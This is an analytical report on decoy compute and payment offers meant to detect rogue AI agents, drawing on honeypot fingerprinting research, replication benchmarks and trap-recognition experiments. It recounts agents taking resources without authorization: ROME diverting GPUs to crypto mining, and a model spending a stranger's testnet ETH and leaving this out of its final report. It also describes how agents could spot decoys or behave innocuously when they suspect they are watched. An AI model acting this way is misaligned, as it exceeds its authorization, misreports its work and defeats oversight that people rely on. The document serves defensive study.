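# Whether capable AI agents would recognize and avoid bait compute and payment offers

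## What bait offers are and how an agent might respond to them

A honeypot is a decoy computer system that a defender sets up to detect anyone who accesses it. It usually looks like a badly protected server. No employee or customer needs it, so anyone who tries to log in is either there by mistake or attacking. A canary, or honeytoken, is a decoy piece of data, such as a fake password or access key left in a file. The defender gets an alert when somebody uses it.

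A bait offer is a decoy offer of computing capacity (compute), credit or money that a defender plants in order to log whoever accepts it. Some people in AI safety want to use bait offers on AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run code, browse websites, open accounts and make payments. A rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside the control or authorization of the people responsible for it, might accept such an offer because it would need compute, and money to pay for it, to keep itself running.

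A capable agent might recognize a bait offer, but it might still accept it, since models in safety tests often identify a trap and then take the bait anyway (the recognition-action gap). Nobody appears to have published a test of how an AI agent responds to a bait compute offer. The available evidence comes from decoys for human hackers and safety tests of models, so any conclusion about compute offers is an inference.

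### A decoy GPU rental, from need to log

A bait offer might be a website that rents out GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, by the hour. It accepts cryptocurrency and skips the identity check, often called know-your-customer or KYC, that an ordinary provider might run. The defender owns the site and logs every visit, payment and command on the rented machines.

Defenders can identify a rogue agent from the log only if several things happen in order. The agent must need compute that it can't get where it already runs, and it must find the bait offer among the real ones. It then judges the offer on price and terms, and perhaps on whether the seller is genuine, and either pays or moves on. If it pays, a defender still has to read the log and work out that the customer was an AI and that nobody had authorized it to rent anything.

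That last step is much harder than it is with a fake server. Nobody has a lawful reason to log in to the server, but many people have one for renting a cheap GPU, including students, small firms, people who hold cryptocurrency, and people who dislike handing over a passport scan. Each of them produces a false positive, an alert that a legitimate person or agent causes by taking the bait. If a thousand customers each rented from the decoy once in a year and one of them was a rogue agent, an alert on every rental would be wrong 999 times.

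Showing that the customer is an AI does not prove that it is rogue, either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more than 1,000 public finance tools built for AI agents. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions, including asset transfers, rather than only read data. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency may therefore be doing what its owner asked. In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, Smith (2026) describes how Christian Posta, a software executive, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine and found that it had also signed him up for Amazon cloud services. This is a single anecdote on a community blog, but it shows how unclear the category could become. Posta's agent exceeded its authorization, so it fits the definition of a rogue agent, but it was hardly the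 runaway system that the bait is meant for.

Advocates of rogue-agent honeypots partly recognize this difficulty and ask for offers that would be very valuable to a young rogue agent but nearly worthless to a business or a private person. The GPU rental meets the first condition but not the second. An offer that met both would give a careful agent reason to wonder who was selling it, because only a rogue agent could want the product. The advocates also suggest placing many decoys early, ranging from crude to well hidden, and pooling the results in a public gauge of the threat. Starting while rogue agents are rare would show how much ordinary business the decoys attract, and a later jump above that level would be a sign of rogue agents. The advocates concede that the most dangerous agents might identify the decoys or not need them, but still expect some benefit from the time that agents would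 waste on checking.

### Why an agent would look for compute

A model could seek compute and money because they help with almost any goal, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. More compute lets it run more copies or run for longer, and money buys compute. Researchers have measured whether current models could obtain these resources.

The AI Security Institute's 2025 benchmark *RepliBench* breaks autonomous replication (a model copying itself across the internet) into four capabilities. The model must obtain its own weights (the files that make up the model), acquire money or compute, install itself on new machines, and keep access to those machines. The institute wrote 20 families of tasks, using simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible, and tested seven leading models on them. Given ten attempts at a task, the best model had a better than even chance of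 succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants, it had a better than even chance in 9 families.

The models did best at the tasks the running example requires. They could navigate a compute provider's website, rent a suitably sized machine and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They failed completely at the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching picture of a fake identity document good enough to fool a simple system. The institute concluded that models without a human accomplice would face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system.

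Together, these results are the best argument for the decoy as described. An agent that can rent and pay for compute but cannot pass an identity check should tend to choose sellers that don't require one. This is an inference from simulated tasks, and it may not hold for long. Image generators had already improved after the institute ran its tests, and the institute expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially. An agent that can pass the check can use ordinary sellers and has no particular reason to choose a no-questions rental.

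Later results show the same pattern. The AI Security Institute found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still best at obtaining compute and money, and keeping access to a machine afterwards was among their weakest areas. These results are more than a year old and the trend was upward, so they are better read as a lower bound on current ability. The tasks were also simplified, and testers told the models to do them. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to unprompted.

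In the original tests, the AI Security Institute saw some models notice that they were in a simulated environment and then refuse to complete the task. So recognition does sometimes lead to avoidance, at least in a laboratory. But refusing didn't deprive those models of anything they needed, whereas a rogue agent short of compute would have to turn down an offer of it.

### What agents have taken without being told to

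Some real cases now bear on whether agents seek resources unprompted, and they look rather different from the shopping trip in the running example.

The best known case concerns ROME, an agent that researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic consistent with cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and their timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. ROME had diverted GPUs meant for its own training to mining, and it had opened an outside connection that could bypass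 the usual controls. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the task.

The researchers describe ROME's apparent attempt to make money as a side effect of optimization, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions against treating it as a conscious choice to go rogue. For a defender placing bait, the motive may matter less than how an agent gets computing power. ROME used chips it already had, so a decoy rental site would have recorded nothing. The alarm came from a firewall monitoring real machines.

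A case from June 2026 comes closer to bait. An OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was asked to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and deploy it on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value outside testing. Deployment costs a fee, and OpenAI had neither supplied a funded wallet nor given permission to spend from any wallet the model found. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model used recovery phrases (the word lists that restore access to a wallet) that developers commonly use, checked balances across 362 addresses and spent from one that held enough. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test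 Ethereum to finish a coding task* adds that the model regarded the funds as abandoned and had a theory about why somebody would have left the wallet open. The model did not mention the spending in its final report.

A funded wallet behind a public phrase is close to what a defender would build as bait, and a capable model took the tokens after thinking about it. But the model went ahead partly because the tokens were worthless, so it might have decided differently if the wallet had held real money. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months after it happened. An alert on the wallet could have notified its owner the same day.

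The other incidents of 2026 happened during security tests. OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation, and OpenAI was dealing with the break-in in July (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a summary from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, describes a model that also reached a cloud company customer's application, submitted code to run there, and used exposed credentials at four or more other services to move and store data. OpenAI reports that in a separate test by the UK institute, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network service providers. The institute counted this as an unsanctioned action but noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

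These cases show that agents do acquire resources without permission. In the wallet case and the security tests, agents used an open wallet, an exposed application and a free registration to continue their current tasks. None of the reports describes an agent comparing GPU rental prices to keep itself running. The free registrations come closest to accepting an offer. An agent with strong hacking skills has less reason to rent compute and may never encounter a bait offer, because it can seize machines instead. For the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers instructed agents to break into servers and start working copies of themselves there.

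### Four outcomes and one log

If a rogue agent does reach the decoy rental, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether it recognizes the offer as a probable decoy and whether it takes the offer.

| | The agent takes the offer | The agent leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **It recognizes the decoy** | The defender gets a log entry from an agent that suspects an audience | The defender gets at most an abandoned visit; the agent knows of a decoy |
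| **It does not recognize the decoy** | The defender gets a log entry and sees how the agent normally behaves | The defender gets at most an abandoned visit; the offer did not suit the agent |

The defender sees only that somebody took the offer, not whether the agent recognized it as bait. OpenAI had the agent's reasoning log in the wallet case, but a defender who meets a rogue agent on the open internet usually won't. An agent that expected to be watched might take the offer and run something harmless on the rented machine, or keep its valuable files off it. A defender who took that behavior at face value would misjudge what the agent was after.

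Leaving the offer alone is ambiguous in another way. An observer can't distinguish an agent that spotted the trap from one that found the price too high, or either from a student who browsed and went elsewhere. Avoidance means leaving the offer alone for any reason, so it is weak evidence that the agent recognized the trap.

An empty log is harder still to interpret. It may mean that there are no rogue agents, that there are some and they never came across the bait, or that they came across it and avoided it. A little arithmetic shows how easily these get confused. Let $N$ be the number of rogue agents looking for compute, $f$ the chance that any one of them finds the decoy, and $r$ the chance that an agent which finds it recognizes it. Let $t_r$ and $t_u$ be the chances that it takes the offer with and without recognition. The expected number of rogue customers is then

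$$N \times f \times \left[\, r\,t_r + (1-r)\,t_u \,\right].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 rogue agents, each with a 1% chance of finding the decoy. An agent that finds it has an even chance of recognizing it, and accepts the offer 20% of the time if it does and 80% of the time if it doesn't. An agent that finds the decoy therefore has a 50% chance of accepting, and the expected number of customers is 0.5. If the agents act independently, the log stays empty about 61% of the time, so a defender who saw an empty log would learn very little about whether there were 100 rogue agents or none. If the chance of finding the decoy were 10%, the same 100 agents would leave the log empty less than 1% of the time.

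So a lack of responses is informative only if the defender has reason to think that agents would come across the bait and that a fair share of them would take it. Assuming that the agents decide independently is also optimistic, because copies of one model would probably judge an offer in much the same way, and a single flaw in the decoy could turn away all hundred at once.

### What a public honeypot has counted

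The nearest thing to a field trial is *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), an attempt to count AI hacking agents on the public internet. Working for Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, Reworr and Volkov ran deliberately vulnerable decoy servers at ten network addresses in various countries. They gave some of the servers names that suggested government secrets and made sure that the search engines hackers use would list them.

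Since most visitors to such servers are simple automated scripts, Reworr and Volkov needed a way to pick out language models. They planted instructions in the text that the servers displayed, a technique known as prompt injection. A script would ignore the instructions, and a person would need time to read them and type, so a visitor that followed them quickly was probably an AI. In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents, roughly one in a million. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was more likely a person who had happened to follow the instructions.

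By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, 3 of which had passed both the instruction test and the timing test. The 14 are attempts from seven network addresses, so there may be fewer separate agents. The rate of potential agents had stayed at about one in a million interactions or a little under, while models steadily improved at the institute's replication tasks.

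This result is useful as history, and it shows that a decoy can pick out a few likely AI visitors from millions of others, but it is a poor guide to how many rogue agents exist. The servers attracted hackers, and an AI that a criminal directs at a server is under its operator's control, so possibly none of the 14 attempts came from a rogue agent. The count also stops before the incidents of 2026. Finally, the method detects only agents that follow the planted instructions, so an agent that read the text, took it for a trick and carried on would have been logged as an ordinary script.

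## What gives decoys away

An agent can recognize a decoy only if the decoy differs from the real thing. Fingerprinting is security researchers' term for identifying a decoy by features that its design leaves behind. Researchers have studied it for about twenty years, almost always on fake servers and other machines. Canaries have the same weakness. *WiP* (2024) reports that default settings, alerting mechanisms and missing features can expose both honeypots and honeytokens. Applying this research to fake GPU rentals or credit offers is again an inference.

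### Why an imitation differs from the original

A decoy has to run cheaply, record what visitors do and cause no harm if an intruder takes it over. Many defenders therefore use a low-interaction honeypot, a program that imitates a small part of a server's behavior. A high-interaction honeypot, usually a real machine with monitoring attached, is much harder to tell from an ordinary machine, but an intruder could use it to send spam or attack other people.

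A simple decoy imitates only a small part of a real server, and even that part is rarely an exact copy. Vetterl and Clayton (2018), in *Bitter Harvest*, traced this to the way developers build decoys. Computers communicate by following a protocol, a published set of rules for exchanging messages. The rules leave some details open, so two programs can obey them and still respond slightly differently. Decoy developers usually take the code that handles the protocol from an existing library, which was never meant to match any particular server product. Real server software also changes over time. In one case, decoy developers missed a harmless change to the most widely used login server.

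Vetterl and Clayton compared nine decoy products with the software they imitate and found thousands of deviations. No decoy fully matched the original. They then scanned 78% of the internet's IPv4 addresses and found 7,605 decoys at 6,125 addresses. Of the decoys, 3,660 imitated web servers and the rest imitated two kinds of remote login service. For the larger group of login decoys, the miss and false-alarm rates were both 1.83% at the setting that made them equal.

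Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices that also estimates whether a device is a honeypot, had classified all of these decoys as real systems. So whether a decoy is obvious depends on who is looking and what they compare it with. Shodan has also mistaken real devices for decoys. *WiP* cites a study of industrial honeypots in which only about 70% of the devices Shodan flagged as decoys were decoys.

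### The main kinds of clue

*SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on honeypots and language models and sorts the clues that reveal a decoy into four groups: its contents and setup, its outputs and behavior, its functional limits, and combinations of many features. The first group covers two problems with different causes. A decoy may look too much like other decoys or too little like a system somebody uses.

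The most direct clue is behavior that differs from the real system's. A decoy may respond in the wrong form, at the wrong speed, or in a way that conflicts with its earlier responses, and it may lack some of the real system's functions. The developers of Cowrie, a popular fake login server, add only the commands that attackers use, and by January 2018 they had covered 34, some only partly. A script that always runs the same few commands would not run into the missing ones. An AI agent that adapts to what it finds is more likely to try something the developers didn't expect, though this is an inference from how such agents work.

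A decoy that is convincing by itself can also be recognized if many others are identical to it. *Detect Me If You… Oh Wait. An Internet-Wide View of Self-Revealing Honeypots* (2019) reports 19,208 honeypots across 637 networks that were very easy to identify from their default settings. Some were probably student projects, but a well-known security center ran one cluster to monitor attacks. Vetterl and Clayton found that operators had also copied identifiers that should be unique. In their first scan, 1,006 of 2,844 fake login servers shared 71 identifying keys.

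Placing many bait offers early works less well if the offers are similar. If a defender builds fifty rental sites from one template, an agent that recognizes one has a good chance of recognizing the others. Building each site separately would avoid this but cost far more.

A decoy may also lack history. A working system collects files, users, mistakes and half-finished jobs, while a new decoy is empty or full of filler. Bridges and colleagues also include among the clues systems that don't fit their supposed role, such as a small household device that appears to run several databases. Missing history is often a weak clue, because a real system may also be new. A GPU seller without past customers might be a decoy or a business that opened last week.

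The limits that stop a decoy from doing harm, called containment, leave a clue that defenders can't easily remove. A responsible defender won't let an intruder use the decoy to attack others, so the decoy blocks outside effects or only pretends to carry them out. An intruder who notices that an action had no real effect has strong evidence of a decoy. Spammers already had a tool that exploited this in 2004. Defenders can make responses more accurate and invent a richer history, but they can't loosen containment without accepting more risk. A decoy rental with real GPUs would avoid most problems of imitation, but its owner would still have to decide how much a suspected rogue agent may do with a working machine and an internet connection.

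### Published flaws and slow repairs

After someone publishes a way to recognize a decoy, its developers can change the software and its operators can install the new version. Until they do, anyone who has read the publication can recognize the decoy. Vetterl and Clayton could measure how slowly operators updated because the fake login servers' responses also revealed roughly which version each one ran.

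One study found that operators had not updated 27% of the fake login servers in the previous 31 months, and only 39% had improvements released seven months earlier. One reason for the 27% figure is that those 758 decoys all ran Kippo, whose development stopped in 2015 and whose author recommended Cowrie instead. But operators had also neglected them, as 546 (72%) were still open to a fingerprinting method that had been public for 44 months. Even among Cowrie's users, only 53% had the seven-month-old improvements.

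Developers were also slow to fix the flaws. Vetterl and Clayton told Cowrie's developer about their first findings in March 2017, and by June 2018 he had fixed only one of the issues. The maintainers of the underlying library agreed that honeypots were an important use for it, but said they had never promised an exact match with the real server. The company behind another decoy, MTPot, accepted that the flaws were vulnerabilities but thought the product still did its job. It had built MTPot to catch Mirai, malware that doesn't check for honeypots.

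MTPot's case is a fair argument for simple decoys, since a decoy only has to deceive the visitors it is meant for. Simple bait might likewise catch an unsophisticated rogue agent, but agents may improve while the bait stays the same. Vetterl and Clayton thought the only lasting fix was for decoys to run the same code as the systems they imitate, and they adapted a real login server to do this.

Operators may not learn that their decoy has stopped working. The tests in *Bitter Harvest* left no meaningful entries in any decoy's logs, so an operator would have seen nothing unusual. Vetterl and Clayton expected attackers to put recognized decoys on blacklists, which would force operators to move them to new addresses. If agents shared a similar list of bait offers, entries in a defender's log could stop without any sign of the reason.

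### Clues from a decoy's surroundings

Many decoys would remain detectable even if their known flaws were fixed. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) counted industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, factories and water supplies, that were reachable from the public internet. In April 2024 they found about 140,000 in 175 countries and suspected that 15% were honeypots. In January 2025 they found about 150,000 and suspected 25%. The suspected devices were decoys or at least had something odd about them.

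Mladenov and colleagues had high confidence only when a device matched a known flaw in a honeypot product, which applied to 1,713 of the 20,342 suspected decoys in April 2024. They identified the rest from context. For example, a factory controller would be out of place in a commercial data center and would not normally offer dozens of unrelated services. Leaving out the low-confidence cases lowers the share of suspected decoys for April 2024 from 15% to about 10%.

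Mladenov and colleagues tested the contextual clues on decoys they had already identified from known flaws. Those clues alone would have exposed 99.8% of 1,612 fake fuel-tank gauges and 91.3% of 115 fake controllers of another type. So almost all these decoys would have remained easy to recognize even if their operators had fixed every published flaw.

These are still rules of thumb, and the researchers could check only a few cases directly. A Dutch research network confirmed that security researchers had set up four devices on the suspect list, and an energy company confirmed that a device classified as real was real. The rules would misclassify a real controller in an unusual place, as well as a decoy inside a factory's own network with few services and no known flaws. Most fingerprinting research has a similar limitation, because scans find only detectable decoys and so provide little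 evidence about carefully hidden ones.

The share of suspected decoys also varies widely by protocol and country. For one rarely used industrial protocol, 92% of the apparent devices were suspected decoys, so an attacker who relied on the worldwide average would be far too trusting. The same attacker would be far too suspicious in Turkey, where Mladenov and colleagues classed only 32 of 9,709 devices as suspected decoys with medium or high confidence. Nobody has a comparable estimate for GPU offers, though the share of decoys among them is probably very small at present.

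### What language models change for defenders

A language model can write much of the material that older decoys lacked, and it can respond to commands that their developers never expected. Bridges and colleagues set out where this helps and where it fails:

| Kind of clue | What a language model can provide | What it cannot provide |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and setup | Varied, believable content that suits the supposed system | A disguise for the machine's underlying network setup |
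| Outputs and behavior | Responses that fit the command and aren't always identical | Natural timing and output that changes live |
| Functional limits | Messages reporting that an action succeeded | The real traffic, files or running programs |
| Many features combined | Enough variety to defeat fixed detection rules | Protection when several clues point the same way |

Early decoys run by language models were not very convincing. Bridges and colleagues describe a test in which five graduate students judged more than 1,400 responses from GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, and found 52% of them believable. Researchers learned little from field trials, because nearly all visitors were simple scripts. Bridges and colleagues conjecture that AI agents are the most suitable target for these decoys, since scripts don't need such detailed decoys and skilled people would see through them.

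Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, tested this kind of decoy against AI attackers. They had language models answer requests as if they were 16 small web applications. Hacking agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash pursued a set goal, such as changing an administrator's password, and could report a suspected honeypot and leave. The same agents also faced simple rule-based decoys, as well as working versions of the applications to measure how often they mistook a real system for a decoy.

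The agents recognized the rule-based decoys in the great majority of runs. They recognized the language-model decoys only 24% of the time on average, and sent them 78.5 requests per visit, compared with 30.7 for the rule-based ones. Even a small, cheap model could run a decoy well enough to deceive most of the agents. The exception was Gemini CLI, which reported many more decoys but also reported real applications at a similarly high rate, so its reports did little to distinguish the two.

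Agents that identified a decoy commonly cited responses that broke the application's specification or contradicted earlier ones. They also cited delays. The median response took 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, depending on the model behind the decoy. A faster model reduced the delay to 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored responses reduced it to 0.2 seconds. But with stored responses, Gemini CLI's detection rate for that decoy rose from 50% to 79%, perhaps because the stored responses fitted the current exchange less well.

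Giving decoys extra tasks also made them easier to detect. When Vero and colleagues told the decoys to persuade attackers that the application was secure, visits became longer, but the average detection rate rose from 24% to 45%. When they told the decoys to try planting instructions for the agent, the rate rose to 50% and visits became shorter. This is a problem for defenders who, like Reworr and Volkov, use planted instructions to identify AI visitors.

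A defender could look for less conspicuous signs. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require an agent to supply information or write some text before it gets access to what it is looking for. The agent's responses were used to identify which of 15 models was behind it, with about 90% accuracy. A rental site already has a reason to ask customers to fill in a form, so the approach might suit bait offers, but nobody appears to have tried it there.

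### What language models change for attackers

Earlier tools for detecting decoys mostly looked for particular flaws or used classifiers trained on a chosen set of features. A language model can consider anything it encounters, such as a strange price, an odd delay or a story that doesn't quite fit, even if none of these is conclusive by itself.

Let $s$ be the decoy share, $k$ the number of clues, and $L$ how many times more common each clue is among decoys than among real systems. If the clues are independent, the probability $p$ that the agent has met a decoy follows from

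$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times L^{k}.$$

Suppose one system in five is a decoy, as in the industrial census, and each clue is three times as common among decoys as among real systems. A single clue raises the probability of a decoy from 20% to 43%, and four clues raise it to 95%. If only one offer in a thousand is a decoy, the same four clues raise the probability to 7.5%. So while bait offers are rare, a sensible agent could notice several odd things about one and still conclude it was probably real.

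Real clues are seldom independent, which makes combining them less useful. A website may have an awkward sign-up form, little history and a slow server all because it was built hastily, and many honest businesses have such websites. An agent might learn little more from several of these clues than from one.

An agent also has to connect what it sees with the possibility of deception. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found that giving AI hacking agents knowledge about decoys raised correct identification from 19% to 97%, with a false alarm rate of 0.7% on the real service. Agents without this knowledge saw the same signs nearly as often but did not interpret them as deception.

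A model's failure to recognize a decoy today therefore gives defenders only weak assurance that it will fail in the future. The same model may recognize the decoy once it has an explanation of what it is already seeing. Someone could put that explanation in its instructions, and an agent with web access might find the published research by itself.

That result concerns well-known open-source honeypots, however, and Pasquini and colleagues note that the agents received specific clues for detecting them. A bait offer that a defender designs from scratch has no published list of flaws. *Honeyval* is the closer comparison, because Vero and colleagues built its main decoys for the experiment. Their agents knew they might meet a honeypot and still missed most of the decoys run by language models. But they caught most of the rule-based decoys, which were just as new, so novelty was not enough to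 hide the cruder decoys. The agents in both experiments were trying to break into systems. An agent shopping for compute might look for different signs, or recognize the bait and take it anyway.

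## Recognizing bait and avoiding it are separate behaviors

The main evidence that models can recognize bait and still take it is *Honeyquest for LLMs*, an experiment in which Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), of the security company Horizon3.ai, showed planted traps to 21 language models. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports that the models took 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for people. When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it still took the bait 73.4% of the time.

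A model can also avoid bait without recognizing it. In a second experiment, a small model left every decoy alone because it had already found a real way in, and it showed no sign of suspecting them.

### The questionnaire and its human baseline

The test began as *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024), a questionnaire for people. It contained 174 short displays of the kind an attacker sees while exploring a web application, such as a list of files or a server's response to a request. Of these, 80 were neutral, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained a trap, such as a file called passwords.txt. Participants could mark any line they would attack as an exploit and any line they would avoid as a trap. They didn't carry out any attacks.

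The 47 participants were 35 security professionals, most of whom built security products, and 12 people who played in hacking competitions. When a display contained a trap, they put an exploit mark on the trap in 37% of answers and a trap mark on it in 15%. In the other 48%, they marked only other lines or nothing. They therefore avoided the trap in 63% of answers but flagged it in only about a quarter of those. Some may have had suspicions they didn't record. Even so, it would usually have been wrong to infer that participants who avoided a trap had recognized it.

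The white paper claims that every model took traps at a higher rate than "the best human attackers". But the 37% is an average over all 47 participants, most of whom defend systems for a living, so it doesn't show how the best attackers would have done. Horizon3.ai's web page for the white paper makes the safer claim that every model exceeded the human baseline.

### What the models took

Prinos and colleagues gave the same displays to models from 10 providers and collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each display. The models took more bait than people did in every category, and they also found more of the real weaknesses.

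| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Took the trap, all displays | 37% | 78.5% |
| In lists of files | 42% | 82% |
| In server configuration files | 54% | 87% |
| In server responses | 36% | 84% |
| In records of requests | 30% | 70% |
| Marked the real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |

People marked real weaknesses somewhat more often than traps, a statistically significant difference. The models as a group marked both at almost the same rate. This may not reflect poor judgment, because many of the traps imitate real weaknesses, and Kahlhofer and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to tell the two apart from the display alone.

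The models may also have marked more lines. An answer counts as taking the trap if any of its exploit marks is on the trap, so a respondent who marks more lines will take more traps without being more gullible. Even on neutral displays, where nobody had planted anything, people marked something as exploitable in 44% of their answers. The white paper doesn't report this figure for the models, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 37% and 78.5% comes from freer marking.

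Obvious bait worked especially well on the models, which took conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time. The white paper says that people, by contrast, recognize the same bait 46% to 66% of the time, but these appear to be the rates at which people took it. In the results of Kahlhofer and colleagues, people took passwords.txt in 46% of answers and a file that looked like a private key in 66%. The obvious bait divided people, who marked passwords.txt as a trap in 49% of answers.

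If this carried over to compute, a defender's bait offer could be fairly crude and still work. It might not carry over, because the hacking agents that Vero and colleagues tested recognized most of the crude decoys and were free to leave.

The models also attacked the traps, but the traps did not distract them from real weaknesses. In the human experiment, adding a trap to a display with a real weakness made people 22% less likely to mark the weakness. The models became 9.9% more likely to mark it, but the change was not statistically significant. A rogue agent could likewise take a bait offer and rent compute from a real seller on the same day. The defender would then learn that the agent exists without preventing it from getting compute.

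### How wide the gap is

After voicing suspicion of a trap, models marked it for attack 73.4% of the time and as something to avoid only 20% of the time. Horizon3.ai adds that recognition did not predict avoidance, citing a rank correlation of 0.08 with a p-value of 0.73. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The p-value means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this large about 73% of the time.

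That p-value fits a comparison of 21 models, with one recognition rate and one avoidance rate for each. A correlation of 0.08 across thousands of separate answers would have had a far smaller p-value. So models that often name traps take about as many as models that rarely do. The correlation doesn't show whether a given model is less likely to take a trap after naming it, but the published averages suggest that it is slightly less likely.

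Let $q$ be the share of traps that the models named, and $u$ the rate at which they took traps they had not named. If the two averages cover the same answers, then

$$0.785 = 0.734\,q + u\,(1-q).$$

If the models named half the traps, they took about 84% of the traps they didn't name and about 74% of those they did, a difference of about 10 percentage points. The difference would be about 7 points if they named 30% of the traps, and about 17 if they named 70%. Some of it may come from the traps themselves, since the ones that models name are probably more obvious. In any case, the difference is small compared with how often the models took even the traps they named.

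If agents often take bait they suspect, concealing it matters less to a defender. Suppose 84% of agents took an offer they didn't suspect and 73% took one they did. Perfect concealment would bring in at most 11 more customers for every hundred agents that found the decoy. This is not a forecast for GPU rentals, because an agent that has to pay may respond quite differently to its own suspicion.

### What counts as naming a trap

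In the white paper's clearest example of the recognition-action gap, a model called passwords.txt an obvious honeypot because "legitimate users never name files this conspicuously", but still marked it for attack.

The three examples attributed to named models are less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a planted weakness after reasoning that nothing in the display looked like deliberate bait, so it had failed to recognize the trap. Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two decoy lines but attacked a third planted line that it had not flagged. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a server whose banner listed very old software, reasoning that this was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". Kahlhofer and colleagues had labeled that same software version as a real weakness in the original questionnaire.

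These examples are only illustrations, and the 73.4% rests on many more answers, but they show how much the figure depends on what counts as recognizing a trap. If voicing suspicion anywhere in a display is enough, the figure includes cases like Kimi's, where the model avoided what it suspected but took what it didn't.

The instructions may also have produced some of the suspicion, because they asked the models to say which lines looked like traps. A model that marks a trap on every display shows little ability to recognize them. People marked a trap in 9% of their answers to neutral displays, but the white paper doesn't report how often the models did. Without that rate, the models' suspicion may be as uninformative as Gemini CLI's reports were in the tests by Vero and colleagues.

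There is also no human figure to compare with the 73.4%. Participants marked lines but gave no written reasoning, so a person who thought a line was probably a trap but would look anyway would have left only an exploit mark. People may well have a gap between recognition and action too.

### Whether more capable models resist bait

Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick took similar shares of the traps, 73% and 68%, but Opus named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and Maverick in 10%. If each model's two rates cover the same displays, Opus took at least 71 of every 100 traps after voicing suspicion, while Maverick took at least 58 of every 100 without voicing any.

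A defender who saw only the alerts would find the two models nearly identical, but they would probably respond differently if taking bait began to carry a penalty. Opus would already have a suspicion to act on, while Maverick would first have to learn to notice the trap. This is a guess, since the experiment did not add such a penalty.

Horizon3.ai concludes that greater capability does not make models more resistant to traps. All 21 models took between 61% and 92% of the traps, and larger size did not protect them. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each took 92%, while Foundation-Sec 8B, a small model tuned for security work, took 63%.

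Results across successive versions of the same model are more mixed. The share of bait taken fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for 4.7 and 73% for 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. It rose from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for K2.5. These results don't establish a trend, but they make it premature to conclude that greater capability doesn't make models more resistant to bait.

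A weak model can take few traps because it overlooks them along with everything else, rather than because it resists them. Foundation-Sec 8B and another small security model rarely voiced any suspicion, which fits that explanation. A fairer measure would compare the traps each model took with the real weaknesses it found, and give credit only for telling them apart. However, the white paper reports the real weaknesses found only as an average over all the models.

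### What a single answer can show

The models in this experiment did not carry out any attacks. In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, a review of the study, hrbrmstr (2026) explains that each model received one fixed prompt and gave one structured answer, with no tools and no memory of earlier displays. Prinos and colleagues chose this design to separate judgment from planning and action, and they call for further tests with working agents.

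The questionnaire removed most of the reasons an agent would have for acting on a suspicion. Marking a trap set off no alarm, used up no money and didn't end the attack. The models also had to decide from a few lines of text, whereas an agent can first check a seller's history or rent for an hour. And the models could mark as many lines as they liked, while an agent with a limited budget has to choose between sellers. A suspicion that made no difference in the questionnaire might therefore be enough to make the agent choose a different seller. An offer of free credit is closer to the questionnaire, because accepting it doesn't use up any of the agent's budget.

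The models' task matters as much as the missing penalties. They had to pick out the lines worth attacking. A model that marks a suspected trap under those instructions may be reasoning well, because the line is the most promising one on the display, it might be real, and the model hasn't been told what happens if it isn't. The remark by Claude Opus 4.7 seems to reflect this reasoning. On that interpretation, models mark suspected traps mostly because they are following the task, and a rogue agent pursuing its own goals might avoid the traps it recognizes.

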